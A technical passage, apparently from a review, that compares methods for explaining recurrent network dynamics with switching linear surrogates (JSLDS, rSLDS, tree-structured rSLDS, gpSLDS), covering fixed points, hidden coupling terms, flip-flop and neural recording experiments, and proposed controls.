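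The derivative equals $J$ only if $(I - J)E' = 0$. This holds if $E$ is locally constant, so that $E' = 0$ and the surrogate is truly linear around the point. It also holds if $E$ moves only along directions that $J$ leaves unchanged, those with eigenvalue 1. On a line attractor, for instance, $E$ can move with the state along the line without affecting the eigenvalues. Otherwise, the eigenvalues of $J$ do not in general describe the surrogate.

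The difference can be large. At the outer fixed point of the one-unit network, $J$ is 0.166, which gives a time constant of about 0.6 steps. If the slope of $E$ there were 0.5, the surrogate's slope would be 0.166 + 0.834 × 0.5 = 0.583, and its time constant would be about 1.9 steps. If the slope of $E$ were 1.2, the surrogate's slope would be 1.167, and the surrogate would move away from a point that is an attractor according to $J$. The gap penalty discourages these discrepancies where they produce errors on training trials, but no term in the loss directly requires $E$ to be flat.

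The same algebra appears in gain scheduling. *A Comparison of LPV Gain Scheduling and Control Contraction Metrics* (Wang, Tóth and Manchester, 2019) describes a controller whose operating point depends on the measured state. Differentiating the controller produces extra terms, called hidden coupling terms, because the operating point moves, just as $(I - J)E'$ arises here. These terms can make the complete system unstable even when the linear design was stable, because the design treated the operating point as an external variable.

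More generally, Leith and Leithead distinguish a family of linear systems from the single nonlinear system built from it. They discuss a condition called local linear equivalence, which requires the nonlinear system to have the intended linearization at every equilibrium. For the JSLDS, that condition is $(I - J)E' = 0$. It does not determine how far from the equilibrium the linearization remains accurate. If $E$ is constant over a wide region, the surrogate is exactly linear there, but if $E$ is flat only at a single point, the linear description may fail very close to that point.

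The continuity of $E$ can also give the surrogate a fixed point that the network lacks. Suppose that, in the one-unit network, $E$ returns 0 for the state 0 and 0.957 for the state 0.957. Because $E$ is continuous, it must return 0.441 for some state in between. The network's slope at 0.441 is exactly 1, which reduces the update to $a_t = a_{t-1}$, so the surrogate stays at that state. A steep $E$ confines the problem to a narrow zone, which a trajectory may jump across, as the earlier rollout did when it went from 0.4 straight to 0.8. In a larger network, an eigenvalue of 1 would stop movement in only one mode.

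Smith and colleagues report a milder form of continuous variation in some experiments, where $E$ returned clusters of slightly different expansion points that shared essentially the same linear system. They suggest reducing this spread with an extra penalty or a more specialized architecture. Two regimes with equal Jacobians can still differ, because the constant term contains $(I - J)e_t$. Moving the expansion point within a cluster leaves the next state unchanged only if it moves along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue 1.

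Part of the computation may also take place in $E$. When the units are strongly saturated, $J$ is close to zero, so without input the surrogate moves almost directly to $E(a_{t-1})$. The nonlinear expansion network then determines the next state, and the Jacobian does little to explain why the surrogate went there. "Switching" is an accurate description when $E$ has broad plateaus separated by steep transitions, but the architecture does not enforce that shape.

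### Comparison with a standard switching model

A standard switching linear dynamical system, or SLDS, has a discrete hidden variable $z_t$ that takes one of $K$ values. Each value has its own state matrix, input matrix, constant term and noise covariance. In the basic version, $z_t$ changes according to a table of transition probabilities. The recurrent version also lets the continuous state affect those probabilities, which is the role $E(a_{t-1})$ plays in the JSLDS.

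In an SLDS, the analyst must choose the number of regimes $K$ in advance, and each extra regime adds another set of parameters. The JSLDS replaces $z_t$ with the expansion point, which can take a continuum of values with a fixed number of parameters, so there is no regime count to set. For the context-dependent integration network, which has 128 units and four inputs, one SLDS regime of the same size would need 17,024 parameters, excluding its noise covariance. The JSLDS needs 17,024 parameters for the recurrent network's update and another 33,024 for a two-layer expansion network, if the second layer is the output. This total is just under that of an SLDS with three regimes.

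Sharing weights reduces the number of parameters but also restricts the regimes. In a vanilla network, the Jacobians at every expansion point are the same matrices $W$ and $B$ with their rows scaled by the tanh slopes. Two regimes can therefore differ only in these 128 slopes and in their constant terms, whereas an SLDS can learn unrelated matrices for each regime. This restriction makes sense for a surrogate of a particular network, since the network's own linearizations are restricted in the same way.

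Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not easy to make stochastic. Given a starting state and inputs, the JSLDS produces one trajectory. It has no noise model and, unlike an SLDS, assigns no probability to a switch. This matters less when modeling a deterministic network than when modeling a noisy recording.

### Fixed points as parameters of a Gaussian process

Two years before the JSLDS, Duncker, Bohner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning interpretable continuous-time models of latent stochastic dynamical systems*, had already made fixed points part of model fitting. They were modelling noisy measurements of an unknown system, with no recurrent network to copy. The hidden state $x$ follows

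$$dx = f(x)\,dt + \sqrt{\Sigma}\,dw,$$

where $f$ gives the velocity, $w$ is random noise and $\Sigma$ sets the noise covariance. They represent $f$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and restrict that distribution to functions with chosen fixed points and Jacobians. At each fixed point $s_i$, the conditions are

$$f(s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad f'(s_i) = J_i.$$

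The fitting procedure learns the locations $s_i$ and matrices $J_i$ from the data and averages over the remaining details of $f$. The idea builds on Bohner and Sahani's *Empirical fixed point bifurcation analysis* (2018), which treats the fixed points of a learned map and their Jacobians as parameters.

The number of fixed points is unknown in advance, so Duncker and colleagues start with more than they expect to need. The model assigns each point an adjustable uncertainty about whether the velocity there is zero. During fitting, the uncertainty of an unneeded point grows until the point has almost no influence. They tested this on a one-dimensional system with three fixed points by giving the model four, and only the extra one ended up with high uncertainty.

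In this model, the function $f$ stays nonlinear between the fixed points, whereas the JSLDS builds each step from a linear system. The derivative of $f$ at $s_i$ equals $J_i$ by construction, so the model has no hidden coupling term there. It also models noise explicitly. But Duncker and colleagues demonstrated it only on systems with one or two hidden dimensions, while the JSLDS works directly in the state space of networks with 100 or more units.

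Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that the Gaussian process is flexible enough to produce fixed points beyond those it is conditioned on. Someone who looks only at the fitted parameters could therefore miss some fixed points, as could someone who looks only at the expansion points of a JSLDS.

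*Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (Rosinski, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to discrete time, where the fixed-point condition becomes $f(s_i) = s_i$, as in a recurrent network. It combines the approach with a method that does not require a formula for how neural activity arises from the hidden state. The fixed points and Jacobians are again learned parameters, so the analyst can read them directly from the fitted model.

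## What co-training achieved and how it changed the networks

Smith and colleagues tested the JSLDS on the 3-bit flip-flop, on context-dependent integration and on recordings from a monkey's brain. For the two artificial tasks they compared it with nearest-point linearization of networks trained without a surrogate. They scored both methods by relative error,

$$\frac{\lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert},$$

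where $h_t$ is the network's state and $\hat h_t$ is the surrogate's. The table gives averages over every step of a held-out batch of trials, with the standard deviation across ten training runs from different random weights.

| Task | Network | Standard linearization, one-step prediction | JSLDS, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit flip-flop | GRU, 100 units | 0.290 ± 0.021 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
| Context-dependent integration | Vanilla, 128 units | 0.3854 ± 0.0378 | 0.0091 ± 0.0004 |

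The JSLDS's error was 8 times smaller than the standard surrogate's on the flip-flop task and 42 times smaller on integration, even though its test was harder. Smith and colleagues tested the standard surrogate on one-step prediction because its rollouts diverged.

In the flip-flop task, once every bit has a value, each one flips with probability 1/3 per step, so at least one flips on about 70% of steps. If the hidden states sat at the corners of a cube centred on zero, a surrogate that always predicted no change would have an average relative error of about 0.95. This baseline is rough because real hidden states are messier, but standard linearization, with an error of 0.29, probably captures much of the motion, and the JSLDS captures nearly all of it.

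The standard method's error on the integration task is surprisingly large. Each input changes the running sum only slightly, and the ordinary network has a line of fixed points, so most states should be near one. The error may come from the first few steps, before the state reaches the line, or from states so small that dividing by their length inflates the result. Smith and colleagues do not report the error by time step.

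The integration surrogate was easy to interpret. In each context, one mode (the memory mode) had an eigenvalue of 1 and the others decayed quickly. The expansion points formed two lines, one per context, and the state moved along the line in proportion to the strength of the relevant evidence. The selection vector, which is the memory mode's left eigenvector, overlapped strongly with the relevant stream's input direction and was nearly orthogonal to the other stream's. Mante and colleagues had found the same mechanism eight years earlier by linearizing trained networks.

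### One linear system for reaching movements

In the third experiment, Smith and colleagues placed the JSLDS inside LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems), a model that estimates the smooth activity behind noisy recordings of neurons. In LFADS, a recurrent network called the encoder infers a starting state from the spikes in a trial. A second recurrent network, the generator, runs from that state to produce a firing rate for each neuron. The generator fits the data well but is hard to interpret, so the researchers replaced it with a 100-unit GRU and its co-trained surrogate.

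The data came from 202 neurons in a monkey that made reaching movements through a maze, over 2,296 trials of 108 kinds. Each trial lasted 900 milliseconds, or 180 steps of the model. The expansion points varied slightly, but the surrogate's eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so in effect it never switched. Smith and colleagues conclude that the model represents all the reaches with a single linear system. If so, the reaches differ because their starting states differ. They show sample trials in which the surrogate stays close to the generator, but give no average error for this experiment.

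They checked the result against jPCA, an established method for finding rotations in neural recordings. It fits a linear system in continuous time,

$$\dot x = M x, \qquad M^\top = -M,$$

to the leading principal components of the activity. As *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings* explains, such a matrix has purely imaginary eigenvalues, and the velocity is always at right angles to the state. The state can therefore only circle, without growing or shrinking, and each pair of eigenvalues gives a plane of rotation and a frequency.

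Smith and colleagues applied jPCA to the states of the co-trained generator. Four of the surrogate's five leading planes resembled the first four jPCA planes, and their frequencies agreed closely. Smith and colleagues count an angle of 30 to 40 degrees between planes as a strong overlap. The smallest angle between two random planes in a 100-dimensional space is typically about 80 degrees, but the angle expected by chance would be smaller if the generator's states filled only a few dimensions.

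The check supports the surrogate's frequencies and planes. It cannot show that one linear system is enough, because jPCA also fits just one, and it does not test the surrogate's decay rates, which jPCA sets to zero. *Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes how to gauge the effect of this restriction by comparing how much variance the rotation-only matrix and the best unrestricted matrix each explain.

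Smith and colleagues also trained LFADS with the same settings but without the surrogate. That generator had a single fixed point too, so co-training did not create the simple solution. Co-training also did little to solve the problem of choosing between fixed points, because there was only one.

In *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias*, Shah, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found more complicated dynamics in similar maze recordings. Sussillo is an author of both papers. In the later paper, the ordinary LFADS generator had a cluster of fixed points shared by all 107 kinds of reach. When Shah and colleagues gave the generator an extra input for each trial, inferred from the spikes and constant throughout the trial, it had one fixed point per kind of reach. The point's location and the plane of rotation around it changed smoothly with reach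 direction, and the frequency of the main rotation, about 2.5 cycles per second, varied slightly. A single linear system with one centre and one set of planes cannot reproduce these changes.

The two versions in the later paper reconstructed the monkey's movements almost equally well, with scores of 0.842 and 0.844, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either account of the dynamics. The two papers also used different parts of the trial, so the later one is not a failed replication. But ordinary LFADS had one fixed point in the first paper and many in the second, which suggests that the single linear system partly reflects how Smith and colleagues set up their model.

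### A different solution to the flip-flop

Ordinary training gives the flip-flop network a stable fixed point for each of its eight memories. These points form the corners of a cube when plotted by the network's three outputs, with saddles between them. A pulse flips a bit by pushing the state past a saddle, and the network's dynamics then carry it to the new corner.

Co-training produced a different solution. Smith and colleagues found eight marginally stable points at the corners, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When they loosened the cutoff for slow points, they found more marginally stable points between the corners, in place of the saddles. Co-training reached the same solution from different random initializations. When they started from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, co-training replaced that network's working solution with this one.

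A one-unit surrogate shows how marginally stable points can store a bit. With −1 and +1 pulses encoded as [1, 0] and [0, 1], let

$$a_t = a_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad B = \begin{cases} (0,\ 2) & \text{at } -1,\\ (-2,\ 0) & \text{at } +1.\end{cases}$$

The recurrent eigenvalue is 1, so the state stays wherever a pulse leaves it. A +1 pulse adds 2 to a state at −1, and a −1 pulse subtracts 2 from a state at +1. A pulse that matches the current state has no effect. Each regime is linear, and the nonlinearity comes from $B$ changing from one corner to the other.

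Smith and colleagues looked for this pattern in the co-trained GRU, using the six possible pulses (−1 and +1 on each of three channels). At each corner, they multiplied the input Jacobian by each pulse to find how the pulse displaces the state, and took the dot product of each displacement with the nine leading left eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian. The results were essentially zero except for the three pulses that should flip a bit. At the corner (−1, +1, −1), for example, these are +1 on the first channel, −1 on the second and +1 on the third. The task also requires the output to change on the step when the pulse arrives, so they repeated the calculation with the readout weights in place of the eigenvectors, and the same three pulses stood out.

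The recurrent Jacobian first acts on a displacement one step after the pulse. By then the state has reached a new corner, and the expansion network should return that corner instead of the old one. The eigenvector calculation, which uses the old corner's left eigenvectors, therefore determines what persists only if the old and new Jacobians share those eigenvectors, or if the expansion network is slow to switch. The readout calculation does not have this problem because it concerns only the step on which the pulse arrives.

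The need for an immediate flip may also explain why the network changed. The expansion network chooses the expansion point before the pulse has any effect, so the whole change of 2 in the output must come from the input Jacobian at the old corner. At a stable, saturated point, that Jacobian can be so small that the surrogate fails to flip, as in the one-unit tanh network. The surrogate's task loss and the gap penalty therefore favour corners where the network still responds strongly to its input. The fixed-point penalty may contribute too, since it also favours eigenvalues near 1. Smith and colleagues do not test which part of the loss is responsible, but removing one part at a time could show which it is.

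The ordinary and co-trained networks should differ in how they handle noise. A small disturbance soon fades at the ordinary network's stable corners, but in a co-trained network's mode with an eigenvalue of 0.975 it decays with a time constant of about 40 steps. This is longer than the 25-step trial, so repeated disturbances can build up and corrupt the stored bit. The training task does little to discourage this, because its trials are short and its pulses take exact values. Longer trials with noisy inputs and rarer pulses would test whether co-training still produces marginally stable points when the task rewards error correction.

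### Explaining a network or reshaping it

The flip-flop result supports an objection to the method:

1. A surrogate explains a trained network only if it describes the mechanism that this network uses.
2. Co-training changes the network's weights, and on the flip-flop it produced a different mechanism from ordinary training.
3. The JSLDS therefore achieved its low errors on different networks from those on which standard linearization had high errors.
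4. So the errors do not show that the JSLDS would describe any given network better than standard linearization does.

The conclusion holds even where co-training barely changed the fixed points. On integration, ordinary and co-trained networks had nearly the same solution, with a leading eigenvalue of 1 in both contexts. The only difference Smith and colleagues noticed was that the ordinary networks' eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts. Yet the reported error was 42 times smaller for the JSLDS. Either the JSLDS uses much better expansion points, or the networks differ in some way that does not show up at their fixed points, such as how sharply the update curves between those points.

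A vanilla network can reduce that curvature by keeping its units' summed inputs small. Replacing tanh(x) with x gives an error of 8% at x = 0.5 but only 0.3% at x = 0.1. Since the task is linear within one context, a network could become more nearly linear without performing worse. It is unknown whether the co-trained networks did so.

Two controls would show whether the improvement came from a better surrogate or a more linear network. One is to apply standard linearization to the co-trained network. If the linearization's one-step error on the flip-flop fell from 0.29 to around 0.04, most of the improvement would be due to the change in the network. If the error stayed near 0.29, the improvement would be due to the surrogate.

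Smith and colleagues came close to running this control. They searched for the co-trained flip-flop network's fixed points in the usual way and found that the slowest ones clustered around the same eight corners as the expansion points. They do not report the error of linearizing around these points. But if both methods use nearly the same points, they also use nearly the same Jacobians and differ mainly in which point they assign to each state. Unless the nearest-point rule often picks the wrong corner, standard linearization should then do almost as well as the JSLDS on this network, which would make the change in the network the main cause of the lower error.

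The other control is to train only the expansion network, with the weights of an ordinarily trained network frozen. The expansion network could then reduce the loss only by choosing better points, so the experiment would test whether a learned switching rule beats the nearest-point rule on the same network. The run that started from ordinarily trained weights is not this control, because co-training then changed those weights. A poor result might be due to the published design, in which the expansion network does not receive the current input, so a version that does receive it would be worth trying. In both controls, each method should be tested on both one-step prediction and rollout.

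Neither the paper nor its appendix reports these controls, and no later work seems to have run them or replicated the three experiments. Shah and colleagues discuss the JSLDS as related work but do not test it on their data. Other recent studies still search for fixed points after training. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) does so for networks that classify the intent behind a user's request, and accepts a point as fixed or slow when $q$ is below $10^{-8}$. The image classifier in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* has one attracting fixed point at a time. This point moves at every step as the model's memory changes, and the state follows one update behind. A surrogate for that model would need to track a moving point more than choose between several.

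*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* also adds a penalty during training, but for a different purpose, and linearizes the network only afterwards. The study collects about 1,000 slow points from each of two memory periods and examines the Jacobians at the slowest 100. Unlike in co-training, the loss does not reward agreement with a linear surrogate, so training does not directly push the network to look linear.

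### The case for a regularized network

Smith and colleagues treat the change in the flip-flop network as a benefit and as evidence that co-training can steer a network towards solutions that switching linear systems describe well. They suggest that this might also improve robustness and performance on new data, but say larger studies would have to measure any such effect. The marginally stable flip-flop points give some reason to doubt that robustness would improve, at least against noise in the hidden state.

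This is a good reply for someone building a new model, who can choose how to train it. The co-trained flip-flop network performs the task, and its surrogate reproduces its states with an average error of about 4%. The reply does not help someone who wants to understand an existing network, because co-training would replace that network with another one. Even for a new model, it is unclear whether, or how much, the extra penalties hurt task performance, since Smith and colleagues do not report task scores for ordinary and co-trained networks side by side.

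In neuroscience, the ordinary network is only a hypothesis about the brain, so there may be no reason to prefer its mechanism. Shah and colleagues, for example, generated artificial neural recordings from damped pendulums under eight strengths of gravity. Ordinary LFADS fitted the data well but used a cluster of fixed points, each with its own frequency of oscillation, and the starting state had to determine which one applied. The version with an extra input per trial had a single fixed point in each trial, which moved along a curve as gravity changed. It also fitted well and was closer to the system that generated the data. However, its extra input matched a real feature of the simulation, because gravity differed between trials. A preference for nearly linear dynamics would be justified in the same way only if the brain's dynamics are also nearly linear.

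Which network is used as a model of a brain circuit can also affect what an experimenter should expect. If the circuit stored bits the way the ordinary flip-flop network does, its activity would return to the stored pattern after a small disturbance, whereas part of the disturbance would persist if it worked like the co-trained network. A prediction based only on the co-trained network would therefore depend on the training method as well as the task.

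Smith and colleagues also argue that a failure of the JSLDS would be informative, because they expect it to break down only when switching between linearizations at fixed points cannot describe the dynamics well. Training could also fail because the expansion network is too small or does not receive the input, or because the loss weights are badly chosen. Still, repeated failure in co-training would be more informative than a poor fit to a frozen network, which may reflect a peculiarity of that network. Because the weights are free to change in co-training, repeated failure would suggest that the task itself is hard to solve by switching between such linearizations. Smith and colleagues report no such failure in their three experiments, so they have not yet shown where the method fails.

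## Recurrent switching models fitted to trajectories

Fixed-point linearization and the JSLDS both take their linear maps from the network's derivatives, so the analyst needs the network's weights. An analyst can instead record the network's trajectories and, without using the weights, fit a statistical model that divides them among several linear regimes. Researchers have developed this method mostly for brain recordings, where the weights are unknown.

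### From the SLDS to the recurrent SLDS

Written out, the SLDS, whose discrete variable $z_t$ picks one of $K$ regimes at each step, is

$$x_t = A^{(z_t)} x_{t-1} + b^{(z_t)} + v_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + d + w_t.$$

The analyst sees only $y_t$, which might be the activity of a hundred neurons, while the continuous state $x_t$ might have two or three entries. $v_t$ and $w_t$ are Gaussian noise. If the system receives a known input, each regime can also have an input matrix.

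The basic version switches with fixed probabilities, so a regime that persists with probability $p$ at each step lasts $1/(1-p)$ steps on average, and its most likely duration is always one step. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* that such a model cannot learn that a switch happens whenever the continuous state enters a particular region. This is a serious fault in a surrogate for a deterministic network, because the network does not change its behaviour at random.

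Their recurrent version, the rSLDS, computes $K-1$ scores from the previous continuous state, $\nu_t = R x_{t-1} + r$, and converts them into probabilities with the logistic function $\sigma(\nu) = 1/(1+e^{-\nu})$:

$$P(z_t = k) = \sigma(\nu_{t,k}) \prod_{j<k} \bigl(1 - \sigma(\nu_{t,j})\bigr) \quad \text{for } k < K.$$

Stick-breaking gives the first regime a share of the total probability, the second a share of what is left, and so on until the last regime gets the remainder. In the full model, $R$ and $r$ also depend on the previous regime, and setting $R$ to zero recovers the ordinary SLDS. A "recurrence-only" version drops the dependence on the previous regime, and Linderman and colleagues recommend it as easy to interpret and plot.

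Each score is a linear function of the state, so it is zero along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. The boundaries between regimes are therefore flat, and larger entries in $R$ make them sharper.

The order of the regimes also matters in stick-breaking. In the one-unit network $\tanh(2h)$, the inner regime lies between the two outer ones. It cannot come first in the order, because the first regime's probability is a single logistic function of $h$, which only rises or only falls and so cannot be high only in the middle. If the left outer regime comes first and the inner one second, the scores $-20(h + 0.479)$ and $-20(h - 0.479)$ separate the three regimes. The inner regime has a probability of 0.996 at $h = 0.2$ and 0.83 at $h = 0.4$, which is closer to the boundary.

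### Fitting the model to data

The continuous states, the regimes and the parameters are all unknown. If the analyst knew the regime at every step, the model would be a linear system with changing matrices, and a Kalman filter could compute the continuous states exactly. But with $K$ regimes there are $K^T$ possible sequences over $T$ steps, or about 850 billion for three regimes and 25 steps. Each sequence gives a different distribution over the continuous states, and an exact answer would have to sum over all of them.

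Linderman and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which draws one group of unknowns at a time and holds the others at their current values. Each round has three draws:

1. the continuous states, given the regimes and parameters;
2. the regimes, given the continuous states and parameters;
3. the parameters, given everything else.

In an ordinary SLDS, all of these draws are easy. The first uses a Kalman filter to run forward through the data, then a backward pass to sample the states. The third amounts to a separate linear regression for each regime.

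Recurrence spoils the first draw. The regime at one step is now evidence about the continuous state at the step before, and this evidence enters as a logistic function, which a Kalman filter cannot handle because it needs every term to be Gaussian. The remedy is an identity from statistics called Pólya-gamma augmentation:

$$\sigma(\nu) = \tfrac12\, e^{\nu/2} \int_0^\infty e^{-\omega \nu^2/2}\, p(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

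Here $p(\omega)$ is a probability density that does not depend on $\nu$. Given $\omega$, the expression is the exponential of a quadratic in $\nu$, and $\nu$ is linear in the state, so the term is again Gaussian in the state. In each round, the sampler therefore also draws one $\omega$ for each score used in the regime choice, then runs the Kalman filter as before. Averaging over $\omega$ recovers the logistic function exactly, so the augmentation adds no approximation error. It also makes $R$ and $r$ easy to draw.

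The sampler may explore only the neighbourhood of one solution, so the starting point matters. Linderman and colleagues initialise the continuous states with principal component analysis (PCA) or a similar method, and the regimes with a switching model without recurrence. They then search for a good order of regimes by fitting logistic regressions one after another, each time removing the regime that is easiest to separate from the rest.

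Initialization can substantially affect how accurately an rSLDS identifies regimes. Słupiński and Lipiński (2024), in *Bayesian Inference in Recurrent Explicit Duration Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, call it an open problem. They fitted an rSLDS to a simulated point that moves around an oval track under four regimes, with each run of the data cut into five pieces. The model assigned 31% of steps to the correct regime with five preliminary rounds that held the initial states and regimes constant, and 54% without those rounds. Both results came from the same kind of model with 10,000 sampling rounds.

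The analyst also has to choose the number of regimes, $K$, usually by fitting models with several values and comparing them on held-out data, for instance by how well each predicts many steps ahead. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) instead uses a prior that allows an unlimited number of regimes but favours using few of them. A "sticky" term in the prior raises the probability of staying in the current regime, because otherwise the model tends to switch unrealistically fast. For some networks, theory gives a minimum $K$, such as Tamura and Tanaka's bound of eight regimes for the flip-flop.

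### The Lorenz test

The Lorenz system is a set of three differential equations with chaotic trajectories. The state circles one centre, crosses over to circle another, and returns at irregular times. Linderman and colleagues simulated the system and fitted an rSLDS to 100 binary outputs generated from the state, with a stretch of 200 time steps deleted. The fitted model had two regimes, each a rotation about one of the centres, with a flat boundary between them. It still inferred switches at plausible times in the deleted stretch, with more uncertainty than elsewhere.

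Linderman and colleagues then let the fitted model run freely. Its trajectories were noisy but looked like the original ones, whereas an ordinary SLDS fitted in the same way switched without regard to position and went far from the origin. No linear system can be chaotic, so the switching rule must produce the irregular crossings. They compared the trajectories by eye and reported no error for the simulated ones. Similar-looking trajectories could still differ in how fast they diverge or how often they cross.

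### Coarse and fine regimes

Nassar, Bugallo and colleagues (2018), in *Tree-Structured Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems for Multi-Scale Modeling*, replaced the fixed order of regimes with a binary tree whose leaves are the regimes. At each branching point, a logistic function of the state gives the probability of going left or right. They did not test the three-bit flip-flop, but a three-level tree could split its states by one stored bit at each level, so that the eight leaves would be the eight memories. Ordinary stick-breaking would have to separate the memories, which lie at the corners of a cube, one by one.

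The tree also has matrices at its internal nodes. Under the prior, each node's matrices resemble those of its parent, and the permitted difference shrinks by a constant factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) at each level down. An analyst can therefore get both a two-regime and a four-regime description from a single fit.

The tree-structured recurrent switching linear dynamical system (rSLDS) was tested on the FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a two-variable model of a neuron that fires repeatedly. The data were 100 trajectories of 430 steps, with the last 30 steps of each held out for testing. The two-regime level captured some of the oscillation but settled at a fixed point. The four leaves reproduced the limit cycle and predicted the held-out steps better than a standard rSLDS. On the Lorenz system, the upper level had one regime for each of the attractor's two centres, and the leaves split each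 regime in half. In recordings of 63 neurons from a monkey's visual cortex, the model put two groups of stimulus orientations on separate branches and learned a separate cycle for each group.

Only the leaves generate the trajectories, and the matrices at an internal node are tied only to those of its parent and children. With $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, their expected value is one fifth of the parent's matrices plus two fifths of each child's. The coarse level is therefore an average of the finer regimes, which may differ from the best two-regime model of the same data. If that model is needed, it is better to fit it separately.

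### Applying the method to a trained network

To build a surrogate this way, the analyst runs the network on many trials, records its hidden states and inputs, and usually reduces the states to a few dimensions with PCA. Without that reduction, each regime of a 100-unit network would have 10,100 parameters before any input matrix, and the states may not vary in enough directions to determine them. The analyst then fits the switching model and calculates each regime's fixed point,

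$$x^{(k)} = (I - A^{(k)})^{-1} b^{(k)},$$

if the inverse exists. This point may lie outside the region where regime $k$ applies, in which case the surrogate cannot rest there. If it lies inside, the analyst can map it back to the network's full state space and start a search for the network's own fixed points from there.

Much of the inference becomes unnecessary, because the analyst knows the network's states exactly. Fox and colleagues treat the corresponding case, in which the model applies to the observations directly, and note that the step of sampling continuous states then "does not exist". The Kalman filter, the observation matrix and the observation noise all disappear. In the recurrence-only model, the likelihood of a trajectory is simply

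$$\prod_t \sum_k P(z_t = k \mid x_{t-1})\; \mathcal N\bigl(x_t;\, A^{(k)} x_{t-1} + b^{(k)},\, Q^{(k)}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density and $Q^{(k)}$ is the covariance of $v_t$ in regime $k$. With three regimes and 25 steps this takes 75 terms instead of 850 billion. Pólya-gamma variables become optional, since ordinary optimization can fit $R$ and $r$. Finding the best parameters is still hard, because the likelihood can have many local peaks, so initialization remains a problem.

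Because a deterministic network has no noise, the noise term $Q^{(k)}$ measures the error of the linear approximation and the influence of any dimensions that PCA removed. It needs a lower limit or a suitable prior. Otherwise, a regime could fit a few points perfectly and make the likelihood arbitrarily large.

Fitted matrices also differ from Jacobians. In the one-unit network, if the inner regime covers states spread evenly from −0.479 to 0.479, least squares fits a line with a slope of about 1.71, while the Jacobian at the fixed point at zero is 2. The fitted line is the better approximation over the region as a whole, with a largest error of 0.075, compared with 0.214 for the Jacobian's line. But its slope understates the growth rate near zero. Fitting therefore improves the surrogate's predictions but loses the direct link between its eigenvalues and the network's fixed points.

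The likelihood above measures only one-step accuracy, so an analyst should also test multi-step rollouts. The fit constrains the surrogate only near the recorded trajectories.

Published examples of an rSLDS fitted to a trained network's hidden states are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from simulated systems and neural recordings. Smith and colleagues do not compare the JSLDS with an rSLDS fitted to the same states. That comparison would be useful because an rSLDS can be fitted without changing the network's weights. If the rSLDS matched the JSLDS's error on an ordinary network, there would be less reason to accept the changes that co-training makes.

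### Jumps and false oscillations

At a boundary, an rSLDS changes abruptly from one linear rule to another even if the real system changes smoothly. Suppose that the true update is

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - 0.3 \tanh(2x_{t-1}).$$

When the state is far from zero, it moves almost 0.3 towards zero per step, so two regimes, "subtract 0.3" and "add 0.3", describe its motion there well. Starting from 0.1, the true system goes to 0.041, then 0.016, and settles at zero. The two-regime surrogate instead goes to −0.2, returns to 0.1, and repeats this cycle forever, which an analyst might mistake for a real oscillation.

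Hu and colleagues describe this as a common fault of rSLDS fits, along with the lack of uncertainty estimates for the fitted dynamics. Linderman and colleagues' sampler produces a range of parameter values, but common methods for fitting an rSLDS to data such as spike counts return only one estimate. Near a boundary, the model's uncertainty then appears as random jumps between regimes.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, the gpSLDS, blends the regimes. It is a Gaussian process model in continuous time, like that of Duncker and colleagues, but with a different prior on the velocity function $f$. The prior is defined by a kernel, which gives the covariance between the values of $f$ at any two states $x$ and $x'$:

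$$\kappa(x, x') = \sum_j \bigl[(x - c_j)^\top M (x' - c_j) + \sigma_0^2\bigr]\, \pi_j(x)\, \pi_j(x').$$

The part in square brackets is the kernel of a random linear function whose variance is smallest at $c_j$. The diagonal matrix $M$ controls how steep the function tends to be. The weights $\pi_j(x)$ are positive, add up to 1, and vary smoothly with the state. Two states therefore share information about regime $j$ only if $\pi_j$ is substantial at both. A function drawn from this prior has the form $\sum_j \pi_j(x)\,g_j(x)$, where each $g_j$ is linear, so it is close to $g_j$ where $\pi_j$ is near 1 and is a weighted average of the linear functions near a boundary between regimes.

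In the example above, blending the two constant movements with weights $\sigma(4x)$ and $\sigma(-4x)$ gives exactly $-0.3\tanh(2x)$, which removes the false oscillation. A parameter $\tau$ sets the width of the blend, and the boundaries can also be curved. But within the blend, the derivative of $f$ includes terms from the changing weights, similar to the hidden coupling terms in the JSLDS, so the eigenvalues of a single regime describe the dynamics only where the weights are nearly constant.

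Hu and colleagues first tested the gpSLDS on two rotations, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, that blend into each other. They simulated 30 trials of 2.5 seconds with 50 artificial neurons and fitted two regimes. The gpSLDS recovered the boundary and found regions of probable fixed points that overlapped with the true ones. The rSLDS located the boundary and fixed points less accurately, and it jumped between the rotations near the boundary. A Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel added a false fixed point outside the region the trajectories visited. The test suits the gpSLDS because the simulated system blends smoothly and runs in continuous time, as the model assumes.

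The advantage was smaller on real recordings. The first set came from 104 neurons in the hypothalamus of a mouse that met two intruders over about 343 seconds. An earlier rSLDS analysis by Nair and colleagues had found an approximate line attractor that seemed to encode an aggressive state. With four regimes and two latent dimensions, the gpSLDS assigned a high probability to slow points in the same area, which supports the earlier finding. Hu and colleagues also compared the fitted models on the data used for fitting, running each one forward from its own states. The gpSLDS, the rSLDS and the standard Gaussian process were about equally accurate for 500 steps, or 33 seconds. Beyond that, the gpSLDS was more accurate than the rSLDS and slightly less accurate than the standard Gaussian process.

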